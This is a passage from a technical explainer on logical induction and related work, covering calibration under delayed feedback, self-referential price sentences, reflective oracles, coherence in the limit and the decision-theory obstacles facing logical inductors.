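dollars. This grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the price is instead above p + ε on infinitely many days, a trader who sells can do the same.

For example, take p = 0.1 and ε = 0.04. The trader buys in full at 6 cents or less and not at all at 8 cents or more, so 1,000 shares cost it at most 80 dollars. If at least 9% of them are good, they bring in at least 90 dollars, minus at most 1 dollar for the unresolved share, so the trader is at least 9 dollars ahead.

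The theorem applies to claims such as "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of pi is a 7", which are easy to write down and extremely hard to check. If no permitted weighting can pick out places where sevens are more or less common than one in ten, a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n converges to 10 cents. When the answer arrives much later, the price of that claim moves to 0 or 1 dollar. The individual prices converge, not only their average, so the market cannot go on pricing half of the claims at 5 cents and the other half at 15.

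Whether the digits of pi count as pseudorandom depends partly on the market, because permitted weightings may use its prices. A logical inductor needs more computing time than any of its traders, and a very slow one could compute the digits. Its prices would then be close to 0 or 1, and a weighting that followed them would pick out the sevens. For that market the digits are not pseudorandom, so the theorem does not apply.

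### Prices for the blocks

The sentences in blocks are not pseudorandom in this sense, because their frequency of truth never converges when every day gets full weight. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with them by checking fewer weightings. They choose a waiting rule f, which assigns each day n a later day f(n), and check only weightings that are f-patient, meaning that the total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds some fixed number.

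For the blocks, f(n) = 10n is a long enough wait, because no block that starts on day n extends past day 10n. Giving day n a weight of 1/n is patient, because the total weight from day n to day 10n is always less than 3, whereas counting every day fully makes that total 9n + 1, which grows without limit. In the example, the 1/n weighting gives a frequency of truth of 43% after three blocks and 30% after four, compared with 90% and 9% when every day counts fully. An f-patient weighting limits the total weight of each block, so a block counts for about as much as a few coin tosses. If the digits are as hard to predict as coin tosses, the weighted frequency converges to 50%.

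The more general theorem requires only some waiting rule f for which the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to p under every permitted f-patient weighting. The price then still converges to p. The frequency p may also vary from day to day and depend continuously on the prices. The only change to the trader in the proof is that it counts a share bought on day n as open until it has the answer and day f(n) has passed. This makes its purchases f-patient, so the assumption covers them.

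The trading firm in the construction includes traders for every efficiently computable waiting rule, and a trader with an unsuitable rule loses at most its budget. The construction therefore does not require choosing a waiting rule to suit the sentences, which avoids the objection to tailored weights in the 2016 paper.

So if the digits are unpredictable, a logical inductor's prices for the blocks converge to 50 cents. Its overall bias keeps swinging between roughly −0.4 and +0.4, because 50 cents is the right price for claims that share an unknown answer.

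### Seeing every answer before the next forecast

Kusum proves a stronger result for a predictor that forecasts a sequence of 0s and 1s and sees each bit before forecasting the next. The bias converges to 0 on every sequence, for every weighting that is a computable function of the forecast, as long as the total weight grows without limit. The weightings do not have to be computable in polynomial time, and the result has no condition on feedback.

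The predictor is a version of Solomonoff's. It averages over a large class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every string of bits. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes K bits gets weight 2^(−K), so the predictor's probability for any string is at least 2^(−K) times the hypothesis's probability. The hypotheses come from randomized programs with access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about such programs. With this oracle, the predictor is itself one of the hypotheses.

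The proof turns a bet against the predictor into a rival hypothesis. Let p be the predictor's forecast that the next bit is 1, let w(p) be the weight, and let y be a number between −½ and ½. The rival copies the predictor but multiplies the probability of the next bit x by

1 + y · w(p) · (x − p)

With p = 0.4, w(p) = 1 and y = 0.5, the factor is 1.3 if the bit is 1 and 0.8 if it is 0. The rival's probabilities are 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which still add up to 1. If a bettor buys half a share, at 40 cents a share, for every dollar of capital, the bettor's capital is multiplied by the same factor. So the rival's probability for all the bits so far, divided by the predictor's, equals the capital of a bettor who started with a dollar and made the corresponding bet on each bit.

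The rival is computable from the predictor's forecasts, so it belongs to the class. If its description takes 20 bits, the ratio can never exceed 2^20, and the bettor never has more than about a million dollars, whatever the sequence. The rest of the calculation is the one that Vovk and colleagues use. If S is the weighted sum of outcome minus forecast and W is the total weight, then

S / W ≤ ln(2^20) / (yW) + y

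With y = 0.05 and W = 10,000, the right side is about 0.08. As W grows, the first term goes to zero, and we can choose y as small as we like. A negative y gives the same bound in the other direction. In defensive forecasting, the forecaster searches for a price at which the bettor can't profit. Kusum's predictor does no such search. The bettor's capital stays bounded because the bettor's view of the sequence is already one of the predictor's hypotheses.

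Two things make this possible, and a reasoner about mathematics has neither. The first is the oracle, whose answers no program can compute. For some reflective oracles, a program can make guesses that eventually stop changing, but it can never tell that they have. The oracle ensures that a rival built from the predictor's own forecasts is in the class. Without it, the argument can fail. Kusum cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who construct a sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits are chosen using the forecasts of Solomonoff's ordinary predictor. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor's probability for the correct bit is at least a fixed amount below 1. They also showed that a rescaled version, whose probabilities add up to 1, does learn rules of this kind.

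The other is that the answers arrive at once, which affects the speed of learning as well as convergence. For the copying rule, Kusum's bounds imply a limit on how many forecasts can be more than 0.1 away from the correct even bit in any sequence that obeys the rule. If the description of the rule and the fixed overhead total 20 bits, the limit is 693 forecasts.

Logical induction also has a limit of this kind, but only on mistakes that a trader can bet on. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, each trader's total gain is limited, so the patient trader above can buy only a limited number of underpriced shares. The market may make any number of further mistakes while that trader waits for an answer. If settling the nth sentence takes 2ⁿ steps, a trader who buys on day 16 may have to wait until day 65,536, and the price can be wrong on all 65,519 days in between. A trader with a larger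 budget can hold more open shares, but the waits soon last more days than any fixed budget can cover.

### Can there be a stronger theorem?

Short delays do little harm to calibration. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives a method for forecasting with delayed outcomes that achieves multicalibration, which is calibration within every group in a given collection as well as overall. The total error over T rounds, divided by T, goes to zero as long as the sum of all the delays grows more slowly than T². If every answer is 100 rounds late, the sum is 100T, so the condition holds. The sum of the delays is roughly the number of unanswered predictions added up over all rounds, so the condition means that the average number unanswered per round shrinks to zero as a fraction of T.

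The blocks violate this condition even if each answer arrives as soon as its block ends. After four blocks the delays total about 506,000, which is 41% of 1,111², and the percentage stays about the same after every later block. With the real digits, the delays are far longer.

No computable market can guarantee a bias that converges to 0 on every sequence of this kind. Suppose the kth block repeats a single sentence: "this sentence's average price over block k is below 50 cents". If the language can describe the market's program, this sentence is quick to write, and the deductive process will eventually settle it by computing the prices. The sentence is true if its average price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so that average is always at least 50 cents from its final value of $1 or $0. The block contains at least nine tenths of all predictions so far, so the overall bias at the end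 of it is at least 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 in one direction or the other. This happens at the end of every block, however much computing time the market uses.

Recurring unbiasedness therefore can't be strengthened to convergence for all permitted weightings. There may still be a provable result between this theorem and unbiasedness from feedback, which requires that a quick program can find each answer before the next prediction counts. Unbiasedness still holds if the number of open predictions is bounded. If at most three are open at a time, for example, one can split the sequence into three interleaved ones that each have good feedback. The result on delayed multicalibration suggests that the number could also grow, so long as the open predictions' share of the total weight goes to zero. Nobody seems to have proved this for logical inductors.

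## Consistency between related claims before proof

A forecaster can be calibrated on each of several sequences of claims and still contradict itself across them. Suppose a program outputs 0 on odd inputs and either 1 or 2 on even inputs, equally often and in no visible pattern. A forecaster prices "the program outputs 0" at $1 on odd inputs and $0 on even ones, and prices "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" at 25 cents each on every input. Its prices are calibrated on each sequence, because the claims at $1 are all true, the claims at $0 are all false, and a quarter of the claims at 25 cents are true. But the three prices add up to $1.50 on odd inputs and 50 cents on even ones, instead of $1.

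A trader gains 50 cents every time by selling one share of each claim on odd inputs and buying one of each on even inputs. Exactly one of the shares pays a dollar, and the trader doesn't need to know which.

The claims priced at 25 cents are never true on odd inputs, so a weighting that selects those inputs would expose the same fault, but only after the answers arrive. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, there is no answer to compare with its price, so calibration doesn't constrain that price. However, a trader who holds all three shares needs only a proof that exactly one of them pays.

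Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor avoids this kind of loss in the long run. Suppose a polynomial-time program can write out several sequences of sentences, and the axioms prove for each n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true. Then the sum of the nth sentences' prices on day n converges to 1. If the sum kept falling below 1 − ε for some fixed ε > 0, a trader could buy the whole set, wait until every plausible world agreed on its value, and buy again. Waiting limits the risk, because until it is proved that one of the sentences is true, there may be plausible worlds in which none of the shares pays.

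### Theorems priced before their proofs

The axioms may not be enough to prove that a program outputs only 0, 1 or 2 for all inputs. But for each particular n, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is a theorem, because running the program proves it. The sentence is quick to write down even if the program takes 2ⁿ days to finish. In that case, on day 50, proving the 50th sentence this way would take about 10^15 more days.

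By the provability induction theorem, if a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to $1, however long the proofs are. If the program instead writes out sentences that the axioms refute, the price converges to $0.

This is a special case of the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies. Every sentence in a sequence of theorems is true, so the weighted share of true sentences is 1 under any weighting. The sequence therefore counts as pseudorandom with frequency 1, without any assumption about unpredictability, and its prices converge to 1. The same trader would exploit a market that kept underpricing the sequence, since every share the trader buys eventually pays a dollar.

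Looking at the nth theorem on day n is fairly arbitrary. A quick program can also write out the even-numbered theorems and the odd-numbered theorems as separate sequences, so a logical inductor eventually learns two theorems a day. By the same reasoning, it learns the n²th theorem by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the prices stay near $1 on all later days. They compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could trust the later ones before working through their proofs.

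Provability induction is only useful together with the other theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues noted in 2017 that a reasoner who gives everything probability 1 also believes every theorem on time. That reasoner is wrong about refutable sentences and prices both a sentence and its negation at $1. Provability induction also gives no computable deadline for when prices will reflect the pattern.

### Linear relations between claims

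If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, many logical relations become linear equations or inequalities. "A implies B" means B − A ≥ 0, and "exactly one of A, B and C is true" means A + B + C = 1. A trader can buy a combination of sentences, such as B − A, as a bundle, which has a price in the market and a value in each world.

Suppose A implies B, but A costs 40 cents and B costs 30. A trader who buys B and sells A keeps 10 cents. Once the process has proved the implication, B pays out in every plausible world where A does, so the trader can always cover what it owes. If A is false and B is true, the trader gains another dollar.

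Garrabrant and colleagues extend provability induction to all such combinations. If every combination in a sequence is worth at least b in every world consistent with the axioms, then for any positive margin, from some day on, the price of the nth combination on day n is at least b minus that margin. The same holds for upper bounds and equalities. A polynomial-time program must be able to generate the sequence, and the absolute values of each combination's coefficients must sum to no more than some fixed number. The coefficients may vary continuously with the prices.

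A logical inductor's prices can satisfy a logical relation between sentences long before it settles which of them are true. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, its prices for a group will eventually add up to about $3, even while it remains uncertain which three. If one price later rises or falls, the others have to adjust to keep the total near $3.

None of this guarantees that the prices of two particular sentences will be consistent on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that on day 17 prices B at 1 cent and "A and B" at 12 cents. The usual formula for conditional probability, Pr(A and B)/Pr(B), would then make A 1,200% likely given B, so they cap the ratio at 1.

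### Unbiasedness for combinations

Recurring unbiasedness also extends from single sentences to combinations. Write the nth combination as

Aₙ = c + a₁φ₁ + … + aₖφₖ

where the φ's are sentences, and c and the a's are numbers. All of these may change from day to day. The theorem on affine recurring unbiasedness ("affine" means linear plus a constant) has four conditions:

- A polynomial-time program writes out the nth combination. Its coefficients are formulas that may contain prices up to day n and vary continuously with them.
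- The absolute values of c and the a's add up to at most some fixed number, the same for every n.
- Aₙ has the same value in every world consistent with the axioms. Call this value Val(Aₙ).
- The weights wₙ lie between 0 and 1, come from formulas of the same kind, and have a total that grows without limit.

Write Pᵢ(Aᵢ) for the price of the ith combination on day i. Then

[w₁(P₁(A₁) − Val(A₁)) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(Aₙ) − Val(Aₙ))] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

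has 0 as a limit point, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Taking Aₙ to be a single decidable sentence gives the earlier theorem.

For example, let Aₙ be "the program outputs 1 on input n" plus twice "the program outputs 2 on input n". Its value is the program's output. If the market prices the outputs 0, 1 and 2 at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the price of Aₙ is 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, which is the expected output at these prices. The theorem then concerns the average gap between expected and actual outputs. It does not follow directly from the theorem for single sentences, because the biases for "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" might come close to 0 on different days.

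Even if A is undecidable, a share of A and a share of "not A" are together worth exactly 1 in every consistent world.

The proof is the same as for single sentences, except that the trader buys bundles of shares instead of shares in one sentence. As before, the bias converges to 0 if a fast program can find the value of each selected combination by the time the next one is selected.

### Prices that settle

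The price of any single sentence converges, whether or not the axioms can decide it. If a price dropped below 40 cents infinitely often and also rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 and sell it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time. All the profit comes from resale, so the trader does not need the sentence to be proved or disproved.

The amount the trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the price, so it starts buying at 45 cents and buys the full amount at 40, then starts selling at 55 and sells the full amount at 60. It must also keep track of its holdings, and the trader in the proof never holds more than one share. If it bought a share every day the price was low, it might buy 10 shares before its first chance to sell, then 100, then 1,000, and its possible losses would have no limit.

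The limiting prices also obey the rules of probability. By a 1964 result of Gaifman's, three conditions are enough for this: theorems have limiting price 1, refutable sentences have limiting price 0, and if A and B exclude each other, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. Suppose the third condition failed, with A at 30 cents, B at 40 and "A or B" at 60. Once the prices had nearly settled and the process had proved that A and B exclude each other, a trader could sell A and B and buy "A or B" every day. The payouts would always cancel, and the trader would keep about 10 cents a day.

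A logical inductor's limiting prices are a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to assign true or false to every sentence. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that, for arithmetic, such a mixture gives probability 1 to every true claim about the output of a program that halts.

Coherence in the limit predates the 2016 work of Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit a 2012 algorithm of Demski's with the same property. Their theorem on affine coherence also relates limiting prices to daily ones. If the limiting prices of a sequence of combinations are eventually all above some level, then for large enough n the price of the nth combination on day n is also above that level, or short of it by less than any chosen margin. This applies even where logic alone imposes no relation. If the first undecidable sentence in each of a sequence of pairs ends up priced at least 20 cents above the second,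 the gap between the nth pair's prices on day n is eventually at least nearly 20 cents.

### No certainty without proof

If the axioms don't refute a sentence, its limiting price is above $0, and if they don't prove it, its limiting price is below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. The proof uses the earlier trader that exploits prices falling towards $0. It starts with $1 and, each time the price halves, spends up to half of its remaining money on one more share.

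If the price went to 0, the trader's number of shares would grow without limit. Since the axioms don't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which every share pays, so the trader would exploit the market. The argument for the upper bound uses a trader who sells instead.

The limiting price can still be very small. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it is at least C × 2^(−K) for any sentence that the axioms do not refute, where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a constant. They also cover theories with infinitely many axioms, such as the standard axioms of set theory. If a reasoner gave each axiom an independent 50% chance, the probability that all of them hold would be zero. A logical inductor's limiting price for the first n axioms together stays above the same positive number for every n, provided the axioms are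 consistent with what the process proves.

If a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove that it does, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of "this program halts" above 0. But for a sequence of such programs and any computable function f, the claim "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" is refutable, so its price on day n converges to 0. Whichever f is chosen, the reasoner comes to expect the nth program to run for more than f(n) steps, without ever being certain that it will run forever.

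### Universal claims and their instances

Gaifman also proposed that as a reasoner checks more and more instances of a universal claim, such as "every number has property F", its probability for the claim should approach the probability that all the instances hold. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each instance is a theorem, because a calculation can find the two primes. After infinitely many instances, Gaifman's condition would require the conjecture to have probability 1.

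A logical inductor does not satisfy this condition. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some universal claims about numbers are true in every instance but cannot be proved from the axioms. Non-dogmatism keeps the limiting prices of these claims below $1.

This also applies beyond markets. At a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a result about computable methods whose probabilities converge. If such a method is coherent in some basic ways and becomes certain of every true claim of the form "every x has a property that a program can check", then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true claims of the form "for every x there is a y". MIRI's *New report* (2014) made the result public.

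To see why, let G be the self-referential claim "for every day there is a later day on which the method gives G less than 1%". Suppose G is false. Then on every day after some day m, the method gives G at least 1%. A program can check this for each day, so the method becomes certain that it holds for every day after m. But this implies that G is false, so by coherence the probability of G goes to 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 1%. So G is true, and its probability falls below 1% infinitely often. Its limit is therefore at most 1%, and the same argument works for any other small positive number.

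The logical inductor's option seems better, though neither is attractive. A small, permanent doubt about a true universal claim is a mild error, whereas near certainty in a falsehood is a serious one.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two requirements for a logic of induction: its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. They prove that if probabilities respect the theorems of Peano arithmetic and satisfy Gaifman's condition, then every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. Peano arithmetic proves every true claim that some number has a checkable property, so these claims get probability 1, and their negations, which are false universal claims, get 0. Gaifman's condition gives true universal claims probability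 1, because each of their instances is provable. The proof then uses the condition again to extend the result to more complex claims, one "for every" or "there exists" at a time.

Such probabilities can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in that language picks out exactly its true sentences. If a computable market's prices converge, their limits are definable, so those limits can't be coherent and also satisfy the condition.

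Earlier frameworks commonly imposed Gaifman's condition and also assumed that every world has only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as its objects. Mercier and colleagues prove that the assumption about objects already implies the condition, so dropping the condition requires dropping the assumption too. The axioms of arithmetic also allow worlds with further "numbers" beyond all of these, where a universal claim can fail even though every ordinary number satisfies it. A logical inductor's remaining uncertainty arises because its limiting prices allow for these worlds.

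Without the condition, a program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit. Mercier and colleagues construct such probabilities by going through all sentences in order, adding each one to the axioms if it is consistent with what is already there and its negation otherwise, and then averaging several of the resulting lists. They also prove that no program can compute coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic, or even approach them steadily from below. If one could, a program could keep choosing sentences or their negations so that the choices together always had positive probability. It would end up with a complete, consistent and computable extension of the axioms, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

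Mercier and colleagues regard probabilities that are computable only in the limit as useless for finite beings, since we never know how far off the current value is, or in which direction. This is a fair objection to relying on a logical inductor's limiting prices, and it also applies to its day-n prices, because nobody can compute when they become accurate. But the day-n theorems guarantee more than the limit does, since they concern prices the reasoner publishes long before the claims are proved.

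They end their paper by asking for a computable method that "learns *logically*", and suggest allowing worlds that are not fully consistent. Logical induction, which they do not cite, already works along these lines. Each day's prices are computable but not fully coherent, and the plausible worlds used to value the traders' bets may contain contradictions that nobody has found yet.

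## Forecasts that affect what they forecast

A logical inductor prices sentences in a language that can describe programs, including the program that computes the inductor's own prices. Some sentences are therefore true or false depending on the prices they get. One example is "my price on day n is below 80 cents", with a new version for each day. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that a sentence can refer to itself in this way. If the market prices this sentence at 70 cents on day n, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar, but if the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. A published traffic forecast can similarly affect its own accuracy if drivers avoid the road where it predicts a jam.

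### Pricing the 80-cent sentence

If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changed, no price would stop them from trading shares of this sentence. Like Dawid's bettor, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell one otherwise, gaining more than 20 cents either way.

Traders in logical induction must place orders that vary continuously with the price. If their combined orders are to buy at low prices and sell at high ones, those orders must sum to zero at some price in between.

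Garrabrant and colleagues call their theorem about sentences that refer to their own prices paradox resistance. If p is a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, and the axioms prove that the nth sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below p, then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p as n grows.

For p = 0.8, the sentence is true when its price is below 80 cents. Suppose the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a full share at 75 cents or less, proportionally less as the price rises from 75 to 80 cents, and nothing at 80 cents or more, never holding more than one unsettled share. Each share it bought would pay a dollar once the deductive process had run the market's program and confirmed the price. The trader would gain at least 20 cents a share and never have more than 80 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market. If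 the price were instead 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares. Every share it sold would turn out worthless, and it would keep at least 80 cents for each.

The 5-cent margin can shrink over time. A trader can write the number 2ⁿ in n + 1 binary digits, so on day n its formula can switch from full trade to no trade over a price change of 2⁻ⁿ dollars. From some day on, the price must therefore be within 2⁻ⁿ dollars of 80 cents. For n = 100, this margin is less than 10^(−30) dollars.

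The sentence is true if its price falls just below 80 cents and false if the price is exactly 80 cents or just above. The price can't always fall just below, because a trader who bought a share every time would gain about 20 cents on each. It can't always fall just above either, because a seller would gain about 80 cents on each. By recurring unbiasedness, 0.8 is a limit point of the fraction of such sentences that are true. Roughly speaking, four prices in five land just below 80 cents and one lands just above, in no pattern that an efficient trader can find. Once the day is over, anyone who calculates the price to enough digits can tell whether the sentence is true. But a trader has to submit its formula before the price exists, and working out the price in advance takes more time than an efficient trader has.

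Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate such forecasts with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10am tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability for it should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability should rise. By 10am your probability is so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will report.

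A constant price of 79 cents would be more accurate than these prices. It would make the sentence true every day and miss by 21 cents each time. Prices that land just below 80 cents four times in five and just above it the fifth time miss by about 32 cents on average. But the constant price fails the criterion, because anyone could profit by buying at 79 cents.

### Beliefs about current and future prices

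A logical inductor also learns its own current prices. For example, suppose the nth claim is that the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, the prices of the claims approach 10 cents. By the introspection theorem, the price on day n of the sentence "the nth claim costs between 5 and 15 cents today" then converges to $1, and the price of "the nth claim costs more than 70 cents today" converges to $0.

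A trader can enforce this without predicting anything, because its order for one sentence can depend on the price of another sentence on the same day. The trader buys the sentence about the claim's price whenever the claim costs between 5 and 15 cents. If that sentence cost only 60 cents, the trader would gain 40 cents a share once the deductive process had confirmed the sentence.

The theorem allows a margin around each end of the range, which may shrink towards zero. If the claim's price is inside the range by more than the margin, the sentence saying that it is in the range must have a price near $1. If the claim's price is outside by more than the margin, that sentence must have a price near $0. The theorem guarantees nothing close to an end, because the trader's order has to shrink gradually to zero there. The theorem would be false without the margin, since the 80-cent sentence is itself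 a claim about a current price and its own price is near neither $0 nor $1.

To describe forecasts of later prices, Garrabrant and colleagues first define an expected value. On day n, the expected value of an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on, up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If these prices are $1, 80 cents, 40 cents and 20 cents on day 4, the expected value is 0.6. The more obvious method of splitting the range into intervals and pricing each one could give an expected value above 1, because several intervals might have high prices before the market reflects that X has only one value.

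By the theorem on no expected net update, as n grows, the price of the nth claim on day n gets ever closer to the market's expected value, on day n, for the claim's price on a later day f(n), such as day 10n. If that expected value is 60 cents, the claim should already cost about 60 cents.

If the claim cost only 40 cents, a trader could buy a share of it and sell a bundle of sentences for 60 cents, where the bundle will pay out the claim's price on day 10n. On day 10n the trader would sell its share at that price, which covers what it owes on the bundle. It would keep 20 cents, minus at most 1/n for rounding, even if nobody ever proved or refuted the claim.

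The bundle contains n thresholds, each with a weight of 1/n. If the later price falls so close to one threshold that nobody can say which side it will land on, that uncertainty changes the expected value by at most 1/n. The theorem therefore holds for paradoxical sentences too.

The self-trust theorem concerns the probability the market should give a claim, assuming the claim's later price will be high. Suppose that on day n the market gives a 10% chance that a claim will cost more than 95 cents on day 10n. Then the sentence "the claim is true, and it will cost more than 95 cents on day 10n" should be worth at least about 9.5 cents on day n. So, assuming the later price will be above 95 cents, the market should already give the claim a probability of at least about 95%, even if the claim costs only 30 cents on day n.

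"More than 95 cents" here means a weight that is 0 at 95 cents, rises continuously, and reaches 1 at a slightly higher price. With a sharp threshold the theorem would be false, as the sentence "my price on day 10n is below 50 cents" shows. On day n this sentence costs about 50 cents, and there is about a 50% chance that its price on day 10n will be 50 cents or more. A sharp version of self-trust would then require a price of at least 25 cents for the conjunction of this sentence and "its price on day 10n is at least 50 cents". But the two contradict each other, so the market learns to price the conjunction near 0. The continuous weight avoids this conflict because the later price will be so close to 50 cents that the weight is practically 0.

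### Reflective oracles

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solve the problem of self-reference with random answers instead of continuous bets. They start from the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players are programs that have each other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither finishes. An oracle that can tell whether any ordinary program halts does not help, because in general it cannot predict programs that use the oracle.

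A reflective oracle is given a program M and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 0.8, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

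- If x is below 0.2, the program outputs 1 with probability above 0.8. The oracle must then always say yes, which makes x equal to 1.
- If x is above 0.2, the program outputs 1 with probability below 0.8. The oracle must then always say no, which makes x equal to 0.
- If x is exactly 0.2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8. The oracle may then use any odds, including 0.2.

So the oracle says yes a fifth of the time, and four fifths of the time the program outputs 1. These proportions are the same as for the 80-cent sentence, but they come from the oracle's randomness instead of the unpredictable last digits of the price.

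On a graph of the required x against the actual x, the required value is 1 up to 0.2 and 0 after it. The diagonal line, where the two are equal, passes through the gap without touching either part. A reflective oracle can answer at random, which fills the gap with a vertical line that the diagonal crosses at 0.2. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that consistent answers exist for all questions at once. Brouwer's theorem covers continuous rules that send each point to a single point, whereas Kakutani's covers rules that send each point to a set of permitted points. Logical induction instead avoids the gap by limiting the traders.

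*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how a program with access to the oracle can find another program's probabilities without running it. The program asks whether a probability is above one half, then asks about one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers locate the probability to within a thousandth. The program can never confirm that the probability is exactly 0.8, because the oracle's answer at that value may be random, so it can't use exact knowledge to contradict itself.

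No ordinary program can replace the reflective oracle in general, and an ordinary, non-random oracle would not do the same job. Kusum explains why in the case of prediction. A non-random oracle cannot be used to compute the best predictor for the hypotheses it makes available. A stronger oracle can be used to compute that predictor, but it also makes more hypotheses available, and the best predictor for those is not computable with it. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of the hypotheses the oracle makes available.

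According to Wyeth and colleagues, a program can approximate some reflective oracles, but, as with the limiting prices of a logical inductor, it can never determine how close its approximation is. Fallenstein and colleagues give a method that an ordinary computer can carry out for some finite sets of questions. The questions must refer only to each other, and each program must have a limit on how often it consults the oracle. The method turns such a set into a game, and any algorithm that solves the game also provides the oracle's answers.

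Suppose each player in a game asks a reflective oracle which of two actions has the higher expected payoff, and takes that action. When the two are equally good, the oracle answers randomly, so the player's choice is random too. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

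Wyeth and colleagues extend this to players who don't know the rules of the game or the other players' strategies and have to learn from experience. They describe strategies for which, in any computable game, the probability that each player is within a small margin of its best response converges to 1. This result requires every player to use the same oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle in effect determines before the game starts which one will be played, and it is hard to see how players who had never met would come to share an oracle.

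### Logical induction from a bounded oracle

Bounded oracle induction rebuilds the logical induction algorithm around a weaker reflective oracle. This oracle only has to be right about programs that finish within a time limit and query the oracle only about programs with the same limit. It can answer other questions at random.

Each day, the algorithm generates a random string of bits, which assigns true or false to each of the first so many sentences. The price of a sentence is the probability that the string makes it true. The prices of a sentence and its negation therefore always add up to $1, with no need for an arbitrage trader. To generate the string on day t, the algorithm takes these steps:

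1. With probability 2^(−t−3), it tosses a fair coin for each bit and stops there. This keeps every string possible.
2. Otherwise, it picks a trader and a budget at random, choosing a budget of b dollars with probability 2^(−b).
3. The trader names a condition that it bets is true, such as "A or B". If the trader has broken its time limit or may have exceeded its budget, the algorithm uses an empty condition that every string meets.
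4. The algorithm draws a string from its own probabilities for that day, leaving out the strings that don't meet the condition.

The last step is circular because the algorithm needs its own probabilities to compute them. It gets them from the oracle by binary search.

To see how this sets a price, ignore the coin tosses and suppose that the algorithm picks a trader who names A half the time, one who names "not A" a quarter of the time, and one with an empty condition the rest of the time. The price of A must then satisfy

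P = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × P

which gives P = 2/3. Each trader puts up a dollar. If A is true, the trader who named A gets back $1.50, which is what a dollar's worth of shares at 67 cents would pay. The trader who named "not A" loses the dollar, and the one with the empty condition gets a dollar back.

No trader that runs within the time limit can exploit these prices. Most of the traders in the proofs of Garrabrant and colleagues never risk more than a dollar a day, and they carry over to the new algorithm. Two proofs need adapted traders, so it is still a conjecture that every property carries over. A weakness of the payment rule is that it rewards traders for moving the probabilities in the right direction, but not for reporting their own beliefs.

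The oracle can solve problems that would otherwise take a great deal of computation. For example, it can tell whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

### From prices to choices

A reasoner may want to use its prices to decide what to do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses programs that can read each other's code before they play a game. Some cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will. Levine suggests that a logical inductor could supply a degree of confidence when no proof is available yet, but the program still needs a rule for turning that confidence into an action.

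An obvious rule is to estimate the expected payoff conditional on taking each option, then choose the option with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this rule can fail in a very easy problem. Each day an agent takes either 5 or 10 dollars, for a payoff of 0.5 or 1. There is a logical inductor with which an agent following the rule ends up always taking the 5 dollars.

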